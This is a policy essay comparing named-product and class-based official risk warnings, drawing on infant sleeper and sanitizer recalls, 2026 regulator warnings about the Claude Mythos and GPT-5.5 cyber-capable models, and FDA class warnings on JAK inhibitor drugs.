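# Naming Specific AI Products or Capability Classes in Official Risk Warnings

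## What an official warning can name, and why the choice matters

An official risk warning is a statement by a public body that a product or technology poses a risk, whether or not it is binding. Agencies that oversee drugs, cars and household goods have issued such warnings for decades, and bank supervisors and cybersecurity agencies now issue them about artificial intelligence. The drafter must decide how to identify the source of the risk. A named warning identifies a particular vendor, product or version. A class warning covers every product that shares a mechanism, a function or a level of capability, without naming any of them. A named example is a class warning that mentions one product as an illustration.

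On 29 April 2026, Canada's federal bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), wrote in an email to the technology, security and risk chiefs of banks and insurers that "advanced artificial intelligence models, such as Anthropic Claude Mythos" shorten the time available for dealing with risks. Claude Mythos, a model from the US company Anthropic, is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Reuters obtained the email and questioned OSFI, which replied that "our focus is not the technology itself" but how institutions govern and manage the risks of using it, according to Balu (2026), in *Canada Regulator Warns Banks About Cyber Risks of Anthropic's Claude Mythos*. The Next Web's *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks* pointed out that regulators do not usually name products. Since OSFI was concerned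 with the conduct of banks, it could have left the name out. Whether it should have depends on what the name let the banks do and what it might have led them to overlook.

### From a company to a quantity of computation

A warning can identify a risk at seven levels, and two ordinary products, hand sanitizer and infant sleepers, illustrate most of them. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found methanol, a poisonous alcohol, in many sanitizers from Mexico. It barred 37 Mexican companies from exporting their products, Mexico News Daily reported. This approach identifies the risk by vendor and covers everything a company ships, including untested goods, so it makes the most sense when the problem is the company itself, such as a dirty factory or an owner the agency distrusts.

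Naming a product is narrower. *Fisher-Price Recalls Rock ‘n Play Sleepers Due to Reports of Deaths* (2019), a notice from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), covered every model of one inclined sleeper for babies, about 4.7 million units, after infants had rolled over in it and died. Naming a version is narrower still. When Summer Infant recalled a sleeper of its own, CPSC told owners to look for the model number 91394 on the cross bar tube of the frame. For AI, a version is a particular release of a model, which may behave differently from earlier and later releases under the same name. OSFI's published bulletin, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2026), was more exact about the version than its email, referring to "Claude Mythos Preview".

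Sometimes the hazard is in a component that many products share. Methanol could enter sanitizer with the raw alcohol, so the FDA also issued guidance on testing alcohol before drug makers use it, according to its *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Update*. A warning about a bad ingredient reaches brands the agency has never heard of, provided their makers know what they bought.

A class by mechanism groups products by how they work. In October 2019, the CPSC cautioned parents about inclined infant sleep products in general, citing a study of the danger at higher angles (CPSC, 2019). OSFI's *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) grouped AI in a similar way, covering systems that create content and systems that reason and act on their own, and named no product.

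A warning can also define a class of AI by a capability threshold, a set level of measured ability such as a score on a test of hacking skill. A close parallel is the US ban on infant sleepers with a surface inclined more than 10 degrees, set out in CPSC's *Inclined Sleepers*. A threshold needs an agreed test, because otherwise a maker and an inspector could measure the same sleeper and disagree about whether it was legal. In CPSC's *Inclined Sleeper FAQs*, agency staff recommend measuring the maximum angle along the baby's head-to-toe axis, relative to horizontal, by the method in an existing safety standard.

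The last level is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A compute threshold uses that number as a proxy for capability, much as many countries tie motorcycle licences to engine size, which is easy to check but only loosely related to speed. The loose link between compute and capability has become a practical problem. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. McCandlish warned that a 10²⁶ threshold alone could miss capable models. Anthropic had called that figure a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's law on large AI developers, but since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵.

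"Most" leaves room for exceptions. Replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, Vladimir Nesov noted that Mythos may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold could then cover the model that alarmed the banks and still miss others that advanced the frontier. Outsiders would struggle to check, because laboratories usually keep their training figures secret. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), discussed another kind of limit, based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. That measure doesn't account for the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn, among other things, to write code.

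### Two ways to be wrong

A warning that names specific products may lead readers to overlook equally dangerous rivals. If it describes a class of products instead, readers may give up a safe one or find the description too vague to act on. To illustrate the first risk, suppose that ten products have 1,000 users each and that three of the ten are hazardous. The agency has evidence against one of the three and names it. If its users switch and spread evenly over the other nine products, two of which are hazardous, about 222 of the 1,000 will end up with another hazardous product.

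| What the agency does | Users still exposed to the hazard | Users who give up a safe product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Issues no warning | 3,000 | 0 |
| Names one hazardous product | about 2,222 | 0 |
| Warns against all ten, and everyone complies | 0 | 7,000 |
| Warns against all ten so vaguely that only half comply | 1,500 | 3,500 |
| Sets a measured line that catches the three hazardous products and one safe one | 0 | 1,000 |

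Naming one of the three hazardous products removes only about a quarter of the exposure, but the result depends heavily on market share. If the named product had 6,400 of the 10,000 users and the other nine had 400 each, the same warning would cut exposure from 7,200 people to about 2,222. Naming the dominant product can therefore greatly reduce exposure even when rivals are just as hazardous. The measured line does best in the table only because the example assumes a test that tracks the hazard closely, and an agency facing a new danger may not have such a test.

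The infant sleeper recalls were close to the invented case. Two weeks after the Fisher-Price recall, Kids II recalled its own sleepers, in which five infants had died since 2012, according to CPSC's *Kids II Recalls All Rocking Sleepers Due to Reports of Deaths*. The infants had died in much the same way, by rolling from back to stomach while unrestrained. A parent who read only the Fisher-Price notice during those two weeks would not have been warned about the Kids II product. The October class warning closed that gap. It named no company, Good Morning America reported, and it covered sleepers that nobody had recalled.

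It also drew the opposite complaint. The maker of the SwaddleMe sleeper, by then called Sumr Brands, at first declined to recall it. The company told Consumer Reports (*The SwaddleMe By Your Bed Infant Sleeper*) that it had received no reports of death or injury and that the product had "significant design differences from other inclined sleepers". A clean record is weak evidence when the harm is rare, since a hazardous sleeper can sell for years before a baby dies in it. But any class warning invites the objection that a particular product differs from the rest of its class, and sometimes that objection will be correct.

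The FDA tried both approaches with hand sanitizer. It kept a public list of products that consumers should not use, and then placed all alcohol-based sanitizers from Mexico on an import alert, its first countrywide alert for any category of drug. Of the samples it had analysed from April through December 2020, 84% broke its rules, and more than half contained toxic ingredients at dangerous levels. The alert would also hold up products like the 16% that complied. The FDA reduced this error by letting importers and manufacturers seek release of their products with evidence of good manufacturing practice.

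Vagueness is the more common weakness of class warnings about AI. *Frontier artificial intelligence*, published by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, the government's cybersecurity agency, defines frontier AI as "the most recent, capable and advanced models available". Nobody could use that phrase to decide whether a given model belongs. This does little harm when the advice is to install software fixes faster, which is sensible whatever model an attacker has. It would be a serious problem if a company had to use the definition to decide which models to approve or block.

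### Who reads a warning, and what force it has

How useful a name is depends on the reader. A user of a named product can stop using it, but that doesn't protect a firm from other people's use of the product, and OSFI was writing mainly to firms that needed such protection. Anthropic distributed Mythos through a controlled-access programme, and none of the Canadian banks that reporters asked would disclose whether it had access. OSFI's suggestions, such as faster patching and stronger authentication, would have been the same without the name. The name did add evidence, because OSFI linked to the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, which a security officer could read and take to the board.

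The company behind a named product learns that it must fix or withdraw something, while its competitors need a description of the hazard precise enough to test their own products against. Other regulators want evidence they can reuse, and if the warning names a product, they know which company to question. All of these readers may also draw conclusions about products the agency left out. Spillover is the effect of a warning on the sales, use or trust of products it does not name. It can help people if those products share the hazard, but it can hurt blameless companies if they do not.

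The legal form of a warning also limits how an agency can identify the risk. Advice to the public, such as the 2019 caution about sleepers, can describe the risk loosely because nobody faces a penalty for ignoring it. In a supervisory letter, an authority describes good practice to the firms it oversees. OSFI's bulletin is close to this form, since it lists measures that "institutions can consider" and ties them to existing guidelines. A label on a product can give every buyer a warning about the whole class, as the health warnings on cigarette packets do regardless of brand.

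A recall needs an identifiable product and, in practice, a company to pay for the remedy. Even then, it may not reach everyone. Kids2, formerly Kids II, repeated its recall in January 2023 after four more infants had died, according to CPSC's *Kids2 Reannounces Recall of 694,000 Rocking Sleepers; Four Additional Deaths After Recall* (2023). Open-weight AI models are even harder to recall because anyone can download their trained parameters, and the maker cannot withdraw or update every copy.

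A ban requires the most precise definition, because companies must be able to tell what is illegal. The ban on inclined sleepers took effect on 12 November 2022 and forbids their sale, manufacture for sale and import, regardless of when the product was made. It applies only to products intended, marketed or designed for infants up to a year old to sleep in. Without that condition, the 10-degree threshold could have covered other seats and supports for babies.

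### Five questions to ask of any warning

Warnings about sleepers, sanitizers and AI models differ widely, but we can ask the same five questions about what a name adds to each. The first is who can act on the name. Makers of contaminated sanitizer mostly left methanol off the label, so shoppers could recognise a dangerous bottle only by its brand and needed the FDA's list. A border inspector could work from the country of origin alone, because he could hold a shipment until the importer produced evidence.

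An agency that names one product often knows more about it than about its rivals, so silence about a rival may reflect a lack of testing rather than a finding of safety. In AI, whether rivals share the hazard can also change soon after the warning goes out. techpartner.news' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* reports that Morgan Stanley's chief executive, Ted Pick, whose bank had access to Mythos, already expected "other competitive products".

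A warning goes stale when the product, its rivals or the evidence change enough to make it misleading while it is still in circulation. A warning that names a product can go stale when the developer releases a safer version under the same name or a more dangerous one under a new name. In October 2026, OSFI (2026) announced a risk update "focused on frontier AI", a label that will outlast any single model. But an older model drops out of that class when newer ones arrive, even though it can do as much harm as before. Class warnings can also go stale because the agency learns more. In May 2018, CPSC (2018) listed the inclined sleeper alongside the crib as a place where parents could create a safe sleep environment, and urged them to use the restraints. Seventeen months later, it cautioned them against using such products at all.

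Companies hold much of the evidence about their own products, and a company that expects a candid report to lead to a public warning has a reason to report less. An agency that withholds product names from the public still needs them itself. The FDA, for example, asks people who report harm from sanitizers for as much information as possible to identify the product, because without it the agency can't trace a bad batch or notice a pattern across brands.

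Naming a company in a warning carries legal risk. The company may go to court, as the Russian antivirus vendor Kaspersky did in the United States, and the agency must then defend both its evidence and its authority. Some of the damage to a company can come from other people's retellings of the warning. An AI-generated entry in an incident monitor hosted by the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, presented OSFI's warning about Mythos as a report of real attacks. According to the entry, *Canadian Regulator Warns Banks of AI-Driven Cyber Threats and Phishing Attacks* (2026), criminals had used "Claude's Mythos persona" to write phishing emails that cost Canadian banks tens of millions of dollars. Neither OSFI's bulletin nor the passages of the email that Reuters published mention any such attack.

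## The 2026 warnings about Claude Mythos: some authorities named it, others did not

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. It gave selected partners access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, soon called bank chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model. GDN Online reported that Canadian bank executives met their regulators shortly afterwards. Many of the people who received written warnings over the next three months had therefore already heard the name.

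### What each authority wrote

Two of the earliest warnings, published a day apart, differed on whether to name Claude Mythos. On 15 April the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) published its *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026), which covered frontier models in general and mentioned no company or product. Its main claim was that such models can "reportedly" cut the time needed to find and exploit a flaw from months to hours. On 16 April the Isle of Man's Cyber Security Centre (CSC) published its *Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview Statement* (2026), which warned about that one product and also praised Anthropic's "responsible restricted approach" to releasing it.

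Singapore's alert did not name Mythos, but readers there could still learn the name from coverage of it. Singapore Law Watch's *Cybersecurity alert in Spore as Claude maker Anthropic tests new AI model* named the company in its headline and mentioned the flaws Mythos had reportedly found in major browsers and operating systems.

It is harder to tell whether India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, named the model. Its advisory of 26 April concerned frontier models such as Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Zee Business' *CERT-In flags ‘high-severity’ AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns*. The Mainstream's *CERT-In warns advanced AI systems are accelerating cyberattack risks* gave the same two examples. Neither outlet put the names in quotation marks, so journalists may have added them. A month later CERT-In published a long guide to defending against AI-assisted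 attacks, *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026), and its chapter on threats does not mention any model.

On 28 April the California Cybersecurity Integration Center (Cal-CSIC), like the Isle of Man before it, used the product's name as a title. Its *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026) covered both how attackers might misuse such a model and how public bodies might use one for defence.

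OSFI sent its email the next day, and the email stayed private until Reuters filed an access-to-information request. After Reuters sent questions, OSFI posted its July bulletin, which does not name a product. The April bulletin is now on its website too.

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, wrote to its firms on 30 April. APRA (2026) referred to "high capability AI frontier models such as Anthropic Mythos" and in the next paragraph called its framework "technology and vendor agnostic". The two are compatible because APRA's rules can apply equally to every model while its letter mentions the one in the news. OSFI likewise told Reuters that it took a "technology‑neutral" approach to models "such as Mythos".

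On 5 May the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) sent a circular to stock exchanges, brokers, funds and other market firms. The subject line of SEBI's *Advisory on Emerging Advanced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tools for Vulnerability Detection* (2026) ends with "(like Mythos)".

British authorities avoided naming Claude Mythos. In a joint statement of 15 May, the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, wrote that "current frontier AI models" already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could achieve.

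New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) issued two letters on 21 May, one about frontier AI and the other about a heightened threat environment. Neither imposed new legal requirements, according to Willkie's *NYDFS issues two industry letters addressing heightened cybersecurity risks from frontier AI* (2026). Orrick's *NYDFS issues dual advisories on ‘frontier AI’ cybersecurity risks* (2026) mentioned only a class of AI when describing the first letter. JetStream Security's *NY DFS Issues Guidance on Preparation for Heightened Cybersecurity Threats* linked the letters to models "such as Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Preview", but the security vendor may have added that example itself. Data Protection Report's *NYDFS issues guidance in a heightened cybersecurity environment* (2026) said that Mythos had "likely" prompted the second letter, which suggests that DFS didn't name it there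 but leaves open whether the first letter did. DFS probably described a class, perhaps with Mythos as an example.

Two European bodies issued warnings without naming a specific AI model or developer. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which watches for threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, adopted a formal warning, *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (ESRB, 2026), on 25 June and published it on 7 July. The European Central Bank (ECB) released a letter to the chief executives of the largest euro-area banks the same day. In the letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026), the chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, told banks to prepare for "emerging AI models" that find and exploit flaws at unprecedented speed.

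| Authority and date (2026) | Words used for the models | Was Mythos named? | Main requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CSA, Singapore, 15 April | "the most recent advanced AI models available" | No | Patch critical flaws, require multi-factor authentication, remove unneeded access |
| CSC, Isle of Man, 16 April | "Claude Mythos Preview" | Yes, in the title | Patch faster, remove exposed systems, involve the board |
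| CERT-In, India, 26 April | Frontier models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, as Zee Business reported | Possibly, as one of two examples | Fix critical flaws within 24 hours, verify every access request |
| Cal-CSIC, California, 28 April | "advanced AI models, like Claude Mythos" | Yes, in the title | Shorten patching times, divide networks, secure privileged accounts |
| OSFI, Canada, 29 April (email) | "such as Anthropic Claude Mythos" | Yes, as an example | Consider faster patching, stronger authentication and AI-based detection |
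| APRA, Australia, 30 April | "such as Anthropic Mythos" | Yes, as an example | Patch promptly, tighten access, plan for the loss of an AI supplier |
| SEBI, India, 5 May | "like Mythos"; "E.g. Claude Mythos" | Yes, as an example, including in the subject line | Patch immediately, audit systems, join a shared monitoring centre |
| FCA, Bank of England and Treasury, UK, 15 May | "current frontier AI models" | No | Fix flaws faster and at scale, manage suppliers, prepare to recover |
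| DFS, New York, 21 May | Models that "amplify the potency, scale, and speed" of finding flaws, as Orrick quoted | Accounts differ | Update risk assessments, consider replacing outdated systems |
| ESRB, EU, 25 June | "Frontier AI Models (FAIMs) with cyber capability" | No | Update security frameworks, coordinate, secure European access to the models |
| ECB, euro area, 7 July, signed by Buch | "Emerging AI models" | No | Submit an action plan by 31 October |

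SEBI's warning is the last in the table that certainly names Mythos. The later warnings came mostly from European authorities, which might not have named it in April either, so the dates alone don't prove that officials changed their minds about naming it. OSFI named Mythos in April and not in July, but its subject had also changed, from attackers who use AI to banks that use it themselves.

### Describing the danger without a name

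The ESRB used a functional definition to describe what it was warning about without naming a product. It defined frontier AI models as "advanced general-purpose AI models capable of materially affecting offensive or defensive cyber operations". "General-purpose" is used as defined in the EU's AI Act, which excludes a specialised program that only scans for flaws. The ESRB left "advanced" undefined. The rest of the definition depends on what a model can do, not who has access to it, and a model that helped only defenders would still qualify.

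Older models drop out of Singapore's class of "the most recent" models as new ones arrive, whereas the ESRB's wording keeps a model in the class for as long as it can make a material difference. This distinction already mattered in April. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a cyber intelligence agency, wrote that researchers had used inexpensive open-weight models to reproduce many of Mythos's techniques for finding flaws. ASD (2026) concluded that it was no longer safe to assume attackers would lag the frontier by many months. A bank that took Singapore's definition literally could ignore those cheaper models, but under the ESRB's it would have to ask whether their effect was material.

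The ESRB did not explain how to decide whether a model belongs to the group. It set no measurable threshold for "materially", unlike the 10-degree limit on infant sleepers, so two competent security officers could disagree about a mid-range model. As with the Canadian cybersecurity agency's loose definition, this did little harm, because the ESRB asked authorities and firms to strengthen their defences against the whole group, not to classify individual models.

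The ESRB's reasons for concern also applied to more than one model. Software makers usually get about 90 days to fix a flaw before the person who found it makes it public. That works when discoveries are rare. If AI finds many critical flaws at once, banks must either leave some unpatched or install patches with less testing, which can cause outages. The ESRB also expected attackers to obtain comparable models eventually "through leaks, theft, independent development, or open access". Of these routes, only leaks and theft would involve a restricted model like Mythos, while the other two would bring the same danger from other models.

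The ECB explained its choice more briefly. Buch called the change a long-term shift in threats rather than "a risk tied to any single tool". She was presumably concerned that a bank that thought the danger was Mythos might learn that Anthropic had restricted access and conclude that it had plenty of time.

This is a good argument against issuing a warning about one model, but a weaker one against mentioning a model as an example. OSFI's April bulletin made almost the same point, that frontier AI is "not a discrete or time-limited event", right after a paragraph that named Mythos. A careful reader would take the same idea from either document, though a hurried one might remember only the name.

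### Whether the name changed the advice

Singapore and the Isle of Man offer the closest to a controlled comparison, since they wrote about the same announcement a day apart. Both told organisations to patch faster, expose fewer systems to the internet, keep an up-to-date inventory and add several layers of defence. Their advice differed only in ways unrelated to Mythos. Singapore gave more technical detail, for example on cloud settings and multi-factor authentication (which requires a second proof of identity besides a password), while the Isle of Man added incident plans and board involvement.

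APRA's letter is better evidence because most of its content predates the model. In late 2025, APRA examined a group of large banks, insurers and pension trustees. It found, among other things, that boards relied too much on vendors' presentations and that few firms had tested how they would replace a critical AI supplier. APRA based its expectations on those findings. It mentioned Mythos in a separate paragraph about cyber threats, and without that paragraph it would have had the same reasons for nearly all its requests.

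SEBI names Claude Mythos in its circular's subject line and covering text, but not in the annexed list of actions. That list uses phrases such as "AI-led vulnerability detection models", which would apply equally to similar products from other companies.

Naming a product changes little when an authority is repeating existing advice, and several authorities had decided not to change their rules. An OSFI spokesperson said in April that it planned no short-term changes to its guidelines in response to the threat, according to The Star's *Bank of Canada, major lenders met on Anthropic AI cyber risk* (2026). The British authorities noted that their statement was "not intended to introduce new expectations".

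The authorities that named Mythos did not make consistently tougher demands than those that didn't. The ECB, which did not name it, set a firm deadline and promised to monitor each bank's plan. It also postponed its annual questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027 so that banks could focus on the work. OSFI, which did name it, listed measures that firms "can consider". SEBI also named it and issued its circular under its statutory powers, while CERT-In set its 24-hour target for critical flaws in an advisory that, as Verma (2026) pointed out in *Frontier AI and Cyber Risk*, is not legally binding. The force of each request seems to have depended on the authority's powers and habits.

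There were two partial exceptions. In one, Cal-CSIC reported that unauthorised users had reached Mythos through a third-party vendor's systems, and concluded that preview environments and vendor portals are part of the risk. Only a warning about a specific product could have described that incident in useful detail. But the information was mainly useful to organisations that shared or hosted access to such models, which most Californian public bodies did not do.

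The other exception was ASD's notice, which named Mythos in order to cite test results. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, had found that Mythos was not dramatically better than earlier models at individual hacking tasks but was the first to link them into a complete intrusion without human help. The test network had no active defenders or alarms. When the testers divided the network into segments or made it more complex, the model often got stuck and needed more guidance. A security officer could use that result to argue for a budget to segment the bank's own network. ASD left its recommendations largely unchanged and wrote that events had confirmed its first advice of 9 April.

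The remaining argument for naming Mythos is that the name makes boards pay attention. This is plausible, since a director who had read about the meeting with Bessent and Powell would recognise "Mythos" sooner than "high capability frontier models". But no one has measured this effect directly, and other authorities reached boards without the name. The ECB wrote to chief executives. Singapore's commissioner of cyber security, David Koh, sent an open letter to the boards and chief executives of companies that own critical infrastructure. Computer Weekly reported that he told them frontier AI had "materially shifted the cyber security baseline" within a month. A letter from a regulator is hard to ignore whether or not it names Mythos, and news outlets were supplying the name anyway, as Cybersecurity Dive did for the New York letter.

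### Sixteen days to the first rival

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos. OSFI mentioned only Mythos in its email of 29 April. On 30 April, APRA also gave Mythos as its only example. The same day, the UK Institute published an evaluation in which GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos. SEBI still named only Mythos in its circular of 5 May.

The comparison comes from two kinds of test. The first has 95 tasks in four tiers of difficulty. In each task, the Institute plants a flaw in a system and hides a token behind it, and the model must exploit the flaw to retrieve the token. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, reports that Mythos passed 68.6% of the expert tier and GPT-5.5 passed 71.4%. In the second test, each model had ten attempts at a 32-step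 attack on a simulated corporate network, and both took over the whole network in some attempts.

Aldasoro and colleagues wrote that GPT-5.5 "performed even better" on the expert tasks, which overstates a gap of 2.8 percentage points. If the 95 tasks were spread evenly over the tiers, about 24 would be at expert level and the gap would be less than one task. But on 7 May, Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) cited a source who considered a specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, roughly equal to Mythos, and a major test that put Mythos narrowly ahead. The two models were close enough that a warning about one should have applied to the other.

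Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos, whereas OpenAI had put GPT-5.5 on general release and reserved only a version with fewer guardrails for approved defenders. The public version's guardrails would have stopped some attacks, so GPT-5.5's test score overstates what a criminal could easily get from it. Even so, OSFI, APRA and SEBI had each named Mythos, which was harder for a criminal to obtain.

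Price was another reason not to concentrate on Mythos. A full attack uses about 100 million tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge. Aldasoro and colleagues estimated that each attempt would cost $5,000–$10,000 with Mythos, about a fifth of that with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Gemini 3.5, and as little as $50–$100 with cheaper models such as Grok or DeepSeek. But if a $100 attempt worked only once in 200 tries, each success would cost $20,000, compared with $10,000–$20,000 for Mythos if it worked half the time. The cheapest model is therefore not necessarily the most dangerous, but the estimates suggest that criminals had alternatives to Mythos.

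The phrase "such as Anthropic Mythos" was still accurate after GPT-5.5 appeared, because it presented Mythos as one example and not as the only model of concern. The Isle of Man's statement of 16 April made more specific claims. It said that no independent evaluation of Mythos had taken place, although the UK Institute had published one on 13 April. It also said that Anthropic had not released the model publicly. Facts like these can change within weeks, so someone has to keep them up to date.

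Three weeks after publishing its notice, ASD issued a dated update that added GPT-5.5, summarised the UK tests and warned that such capabilities "cannot be treated as rare or unique". ASD thus gave readers the concrete evidence that comes with naming a product, while stating explicitly that the danger extended beyond the named products. An agency that uses this method has to keep publishing updates, though, and the April one was soon out of date.

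By June the name "Mythos" no longer identified one model. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* announced a successor to the preview and a sister model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some of the sister model's requests to a weaker model. In November Anthropic released another pair, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Someone reading APRA's letter today has to check its date to know which release "Anthropic Mythos" refers to. OSFI's "Claude Mythos Preview" is exact, but it refers to a model that Anthropic has since replaced.

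### Candour, publicity and share prices

Authorities learned about Mythos largely because Anthropic told them. The company described the model's hacking ability, said it was too risky for general release, and was then named in official warnings. OpenAI had a comparable model within weeks but was named in fewer warnings. A rival laboratory might conclude that it would be better off publishing less about what its models can do, especially since each developer sets its own threshold for calling a capability dangerous.

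Being named in a warning was a penalty only if Anthropic lost something by it. None of these authorities told firms to stop using Mythos, and none accused Anthropic of wrongdoing. The clearest harm was the garbled phishing story in the OECD-hosted incident monitor. False stories like this can damage a company, and an official warning that names the company can give rise to them. It is unknown whether Anthropic lost any customers because of this story.

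The documents give a good deal of support to the opposite view, that the warnings amounted to free advertising. CSC wrote of the model's "striking capabilities". Cal-CSIC told public bodies that "advanced models like Claude Mythos" could review their code and help them hunt for intruders, which is close to a sales pitch. Most of its readers couldn't buy Mythos at the time, but they could buy other Anthropic models. The ESRB called for measures to give the EU access to new frontier models, which regulators seldom do for products they want people to avoid.

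The authorities also cited different sources. Cal-CSIC listed only Anthropic, two security companies and Reuters. One of the security companies, Palo Alto Networks, was a Glasswing partner with access to the model. Cal-CSIC did not cite the UK Institute's evaluation, which was then two weeks old. That evaluation was more measured than Anthropic's description, since it found no dramatic improvement on individual tasks. When an agency repeats a developer's claims, it makes them more credible, and a developer that expects this has a reason to exaggerate. OSFI handled this better by linking to the Institute's results.

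The advertising view looks stronger for Mythos, although nobody has measured the effect on Anthropic's sales. The worry about candour makes more sense for the next company that has to choose between disclosure and silence. Independent testing reduces the benefit of silence. The UK Institute published its results on GPT-5.5 a week after the release, so OpenAI could not have kept that capability quiet for long. A developer whose models no outside body examines could stay out of official warnings for much longer.

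The stocks of several cybersecurity companies fell sharply when Anthropic announced Mythos, so share prices might seem to measure the effect of naming. Aldasoro and colleagues estimated how each stock normally moved with the Nasdaq 100 index, using data from 2 December 2025 to 20 March 2026, before the first leak about the model, and counted any further movement as abnormal. Many observers thought investors feared that AI would make existing security products obsolete. This was a little surprising, because a more dangerous world could also have raised demand for those products.

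We can learn almost nothing about official warnings from the fall. The published chart ends around 13 April, before Singapore or the Isle of Man had written anything. ASD had issued its first notice by then, and the meeting with Bessent and Powell had taken place, so official concern may have added to the drop, but investors were mainly reacting to Anthropic's own announcement. The shares also belonged to other companies, as Anthropic was still privately held. Even if it had been listed, 30 April would have been a poor day to test the effect of a warning, because APRA's letter, ASD's update and the evaluation of GPT-5.5 all came out within hours of one another.

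## Drug warnings: from one medicine to its whole class

When OSFI, APRA and SEBI named Mythos, a comparable model was already on the market. Drug regulators face the same problem whenever one medicine turns out to be harmful, because its competitors often work in a similar way and have had less testing. The FDA has sometimes warned about those competitors too and sometimes about only one drug. Several of these decisions are old enough to check against later evidence.

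### How the FDA warns

The FDA warns about drugs mainly through their labels, which give doctors prescribing information. Most serious hazards go in the label's Warnings and Precautions section. Adding one requires reasonable evidence, but not proof, that the drug causes the harm. The most prominent warning is the boxed warning, which sits inside a black border at the top of the label and covers hazards that can kill or seriously injure. It ordinarily requires data from patients, although severe toxicity in animals can be enough. The FDA can also publish a drug safety communication, a notice to doctors and patients, while it is still investigating. For the most worrying drugs, it can impose a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS), which may restrict who can prescribe or receive the drug.

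Each label belongs to a particular product, so to warn about a class, the FDA has the maker of every drug in the class put similar text on that drug's label. This avoids the vagueness of the class warnings about AI, because the FDA has already decided which drugs belong to the class and doctors don't have to work it out.

### Tofacitinib and its untested rivals

In 2012 the FDA approved tofacitinib, which Pfizer sells as Xeljanz, for rheumatoid arthritis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the joints. The drug blocks Janus kinases (JAKs), enzymes that relay inflammatory signals inside cells. The FDA required Pfizer, as a condition of approval, to run a trial of the drug's effects on heart disease, cancer and infections.

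The trial, ORAL Surveillance, ran from March 2014 to July 2020, according to *Risk of extended major adverse cardiovascular event endpoints with tofacitinib*. Researchers randomly assigned 4,362 patients to tofacitinib at the approved dose of 5 mg twice a day, tofacitinib at 10 mg twice a day, or a TNF blocker, an older type of arthritis drug that patients inject. All the patients were at least 50 and had at least one risk factor for heart disease, such as smoking or high blood pressure. The median follow-up was four years. *Efficacy and Safety of Filgotinib in Rheumatoid Arthritis Patients* gives the number of events in each group:

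| Outcome | Tofacitinib, both doses (2,911 patients) | TNF blocker (1,451 patients) | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death | 98 (3.4%) | 37 (2.5%) | 1.33 (0.91–1.94) |
| Cancer, except non-melanoma skin cancer | 122 (4.2%) | 42 (2.9%) | 1.48 (1.04–2.09) |

The hazard ratio compares how quickly events occurred in the two groups, so 1.33 means a rate about a third higher. To show that tofacitinib was not much worse than a TNF blocker, Pfizer needed the top of each confidence interval to be below 1.8, but both intervals extended above it. The interval for heart events also included 1, so the trial did not establish that tofacitinib was worse, but it could not rule out a large increase. For cancer, the whole interval was above 1. Giving 1,000 such patients tofacitinib instead of a TNF blocker for about four years would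 lead to roughly 8 more heart events and 13 more cancers.

Blood clots had caused concern earlier. *Jakinibs of All Trades* reports that by early 2019 there had been 19 cases of a clot in the lungs among patients on the higher dose and 3 among those on TNF blockers, over similar amounts of treatment time. The investigators moved the high-dose patients to the lower dose, and the FDA warned of clots and deaths at the higher dose only. The final results showed more of both at either dose than with TNF blockers, so the narrow warning was out of date even though the drug had not changed.

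On 1 September 2021 the agency extended the boxed warning about heart events, cancer, clots and death to two competitors, baricitinib (Olumiant) and upadacitinib (Rinvoq). The FDA (2021) acknowledged that neither drug had been through a similar trial, so the risks "have not been adequately evaluated". But it considered that they might be just as risky because they "share mechanisms of action" with tofacitinib. It also limited all three drugs to patients who had not responded to TNF blockers or could not tolerate them.

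Two other JAK inhibitors, ruxolitinib (Jakafi) and fedratinib (Inrebic), were not part of this change. They treat blood disorders, and the FDA required different updates to their labels. The warning therefore covered only the JAK inhibitors used for inflammatory disease, not every drug that works the same way. This was sensible, because a patient with a bone marrow cancer can't switch to a TNF blocker and may accept a risk that would be unreasonable in treating arthritis.

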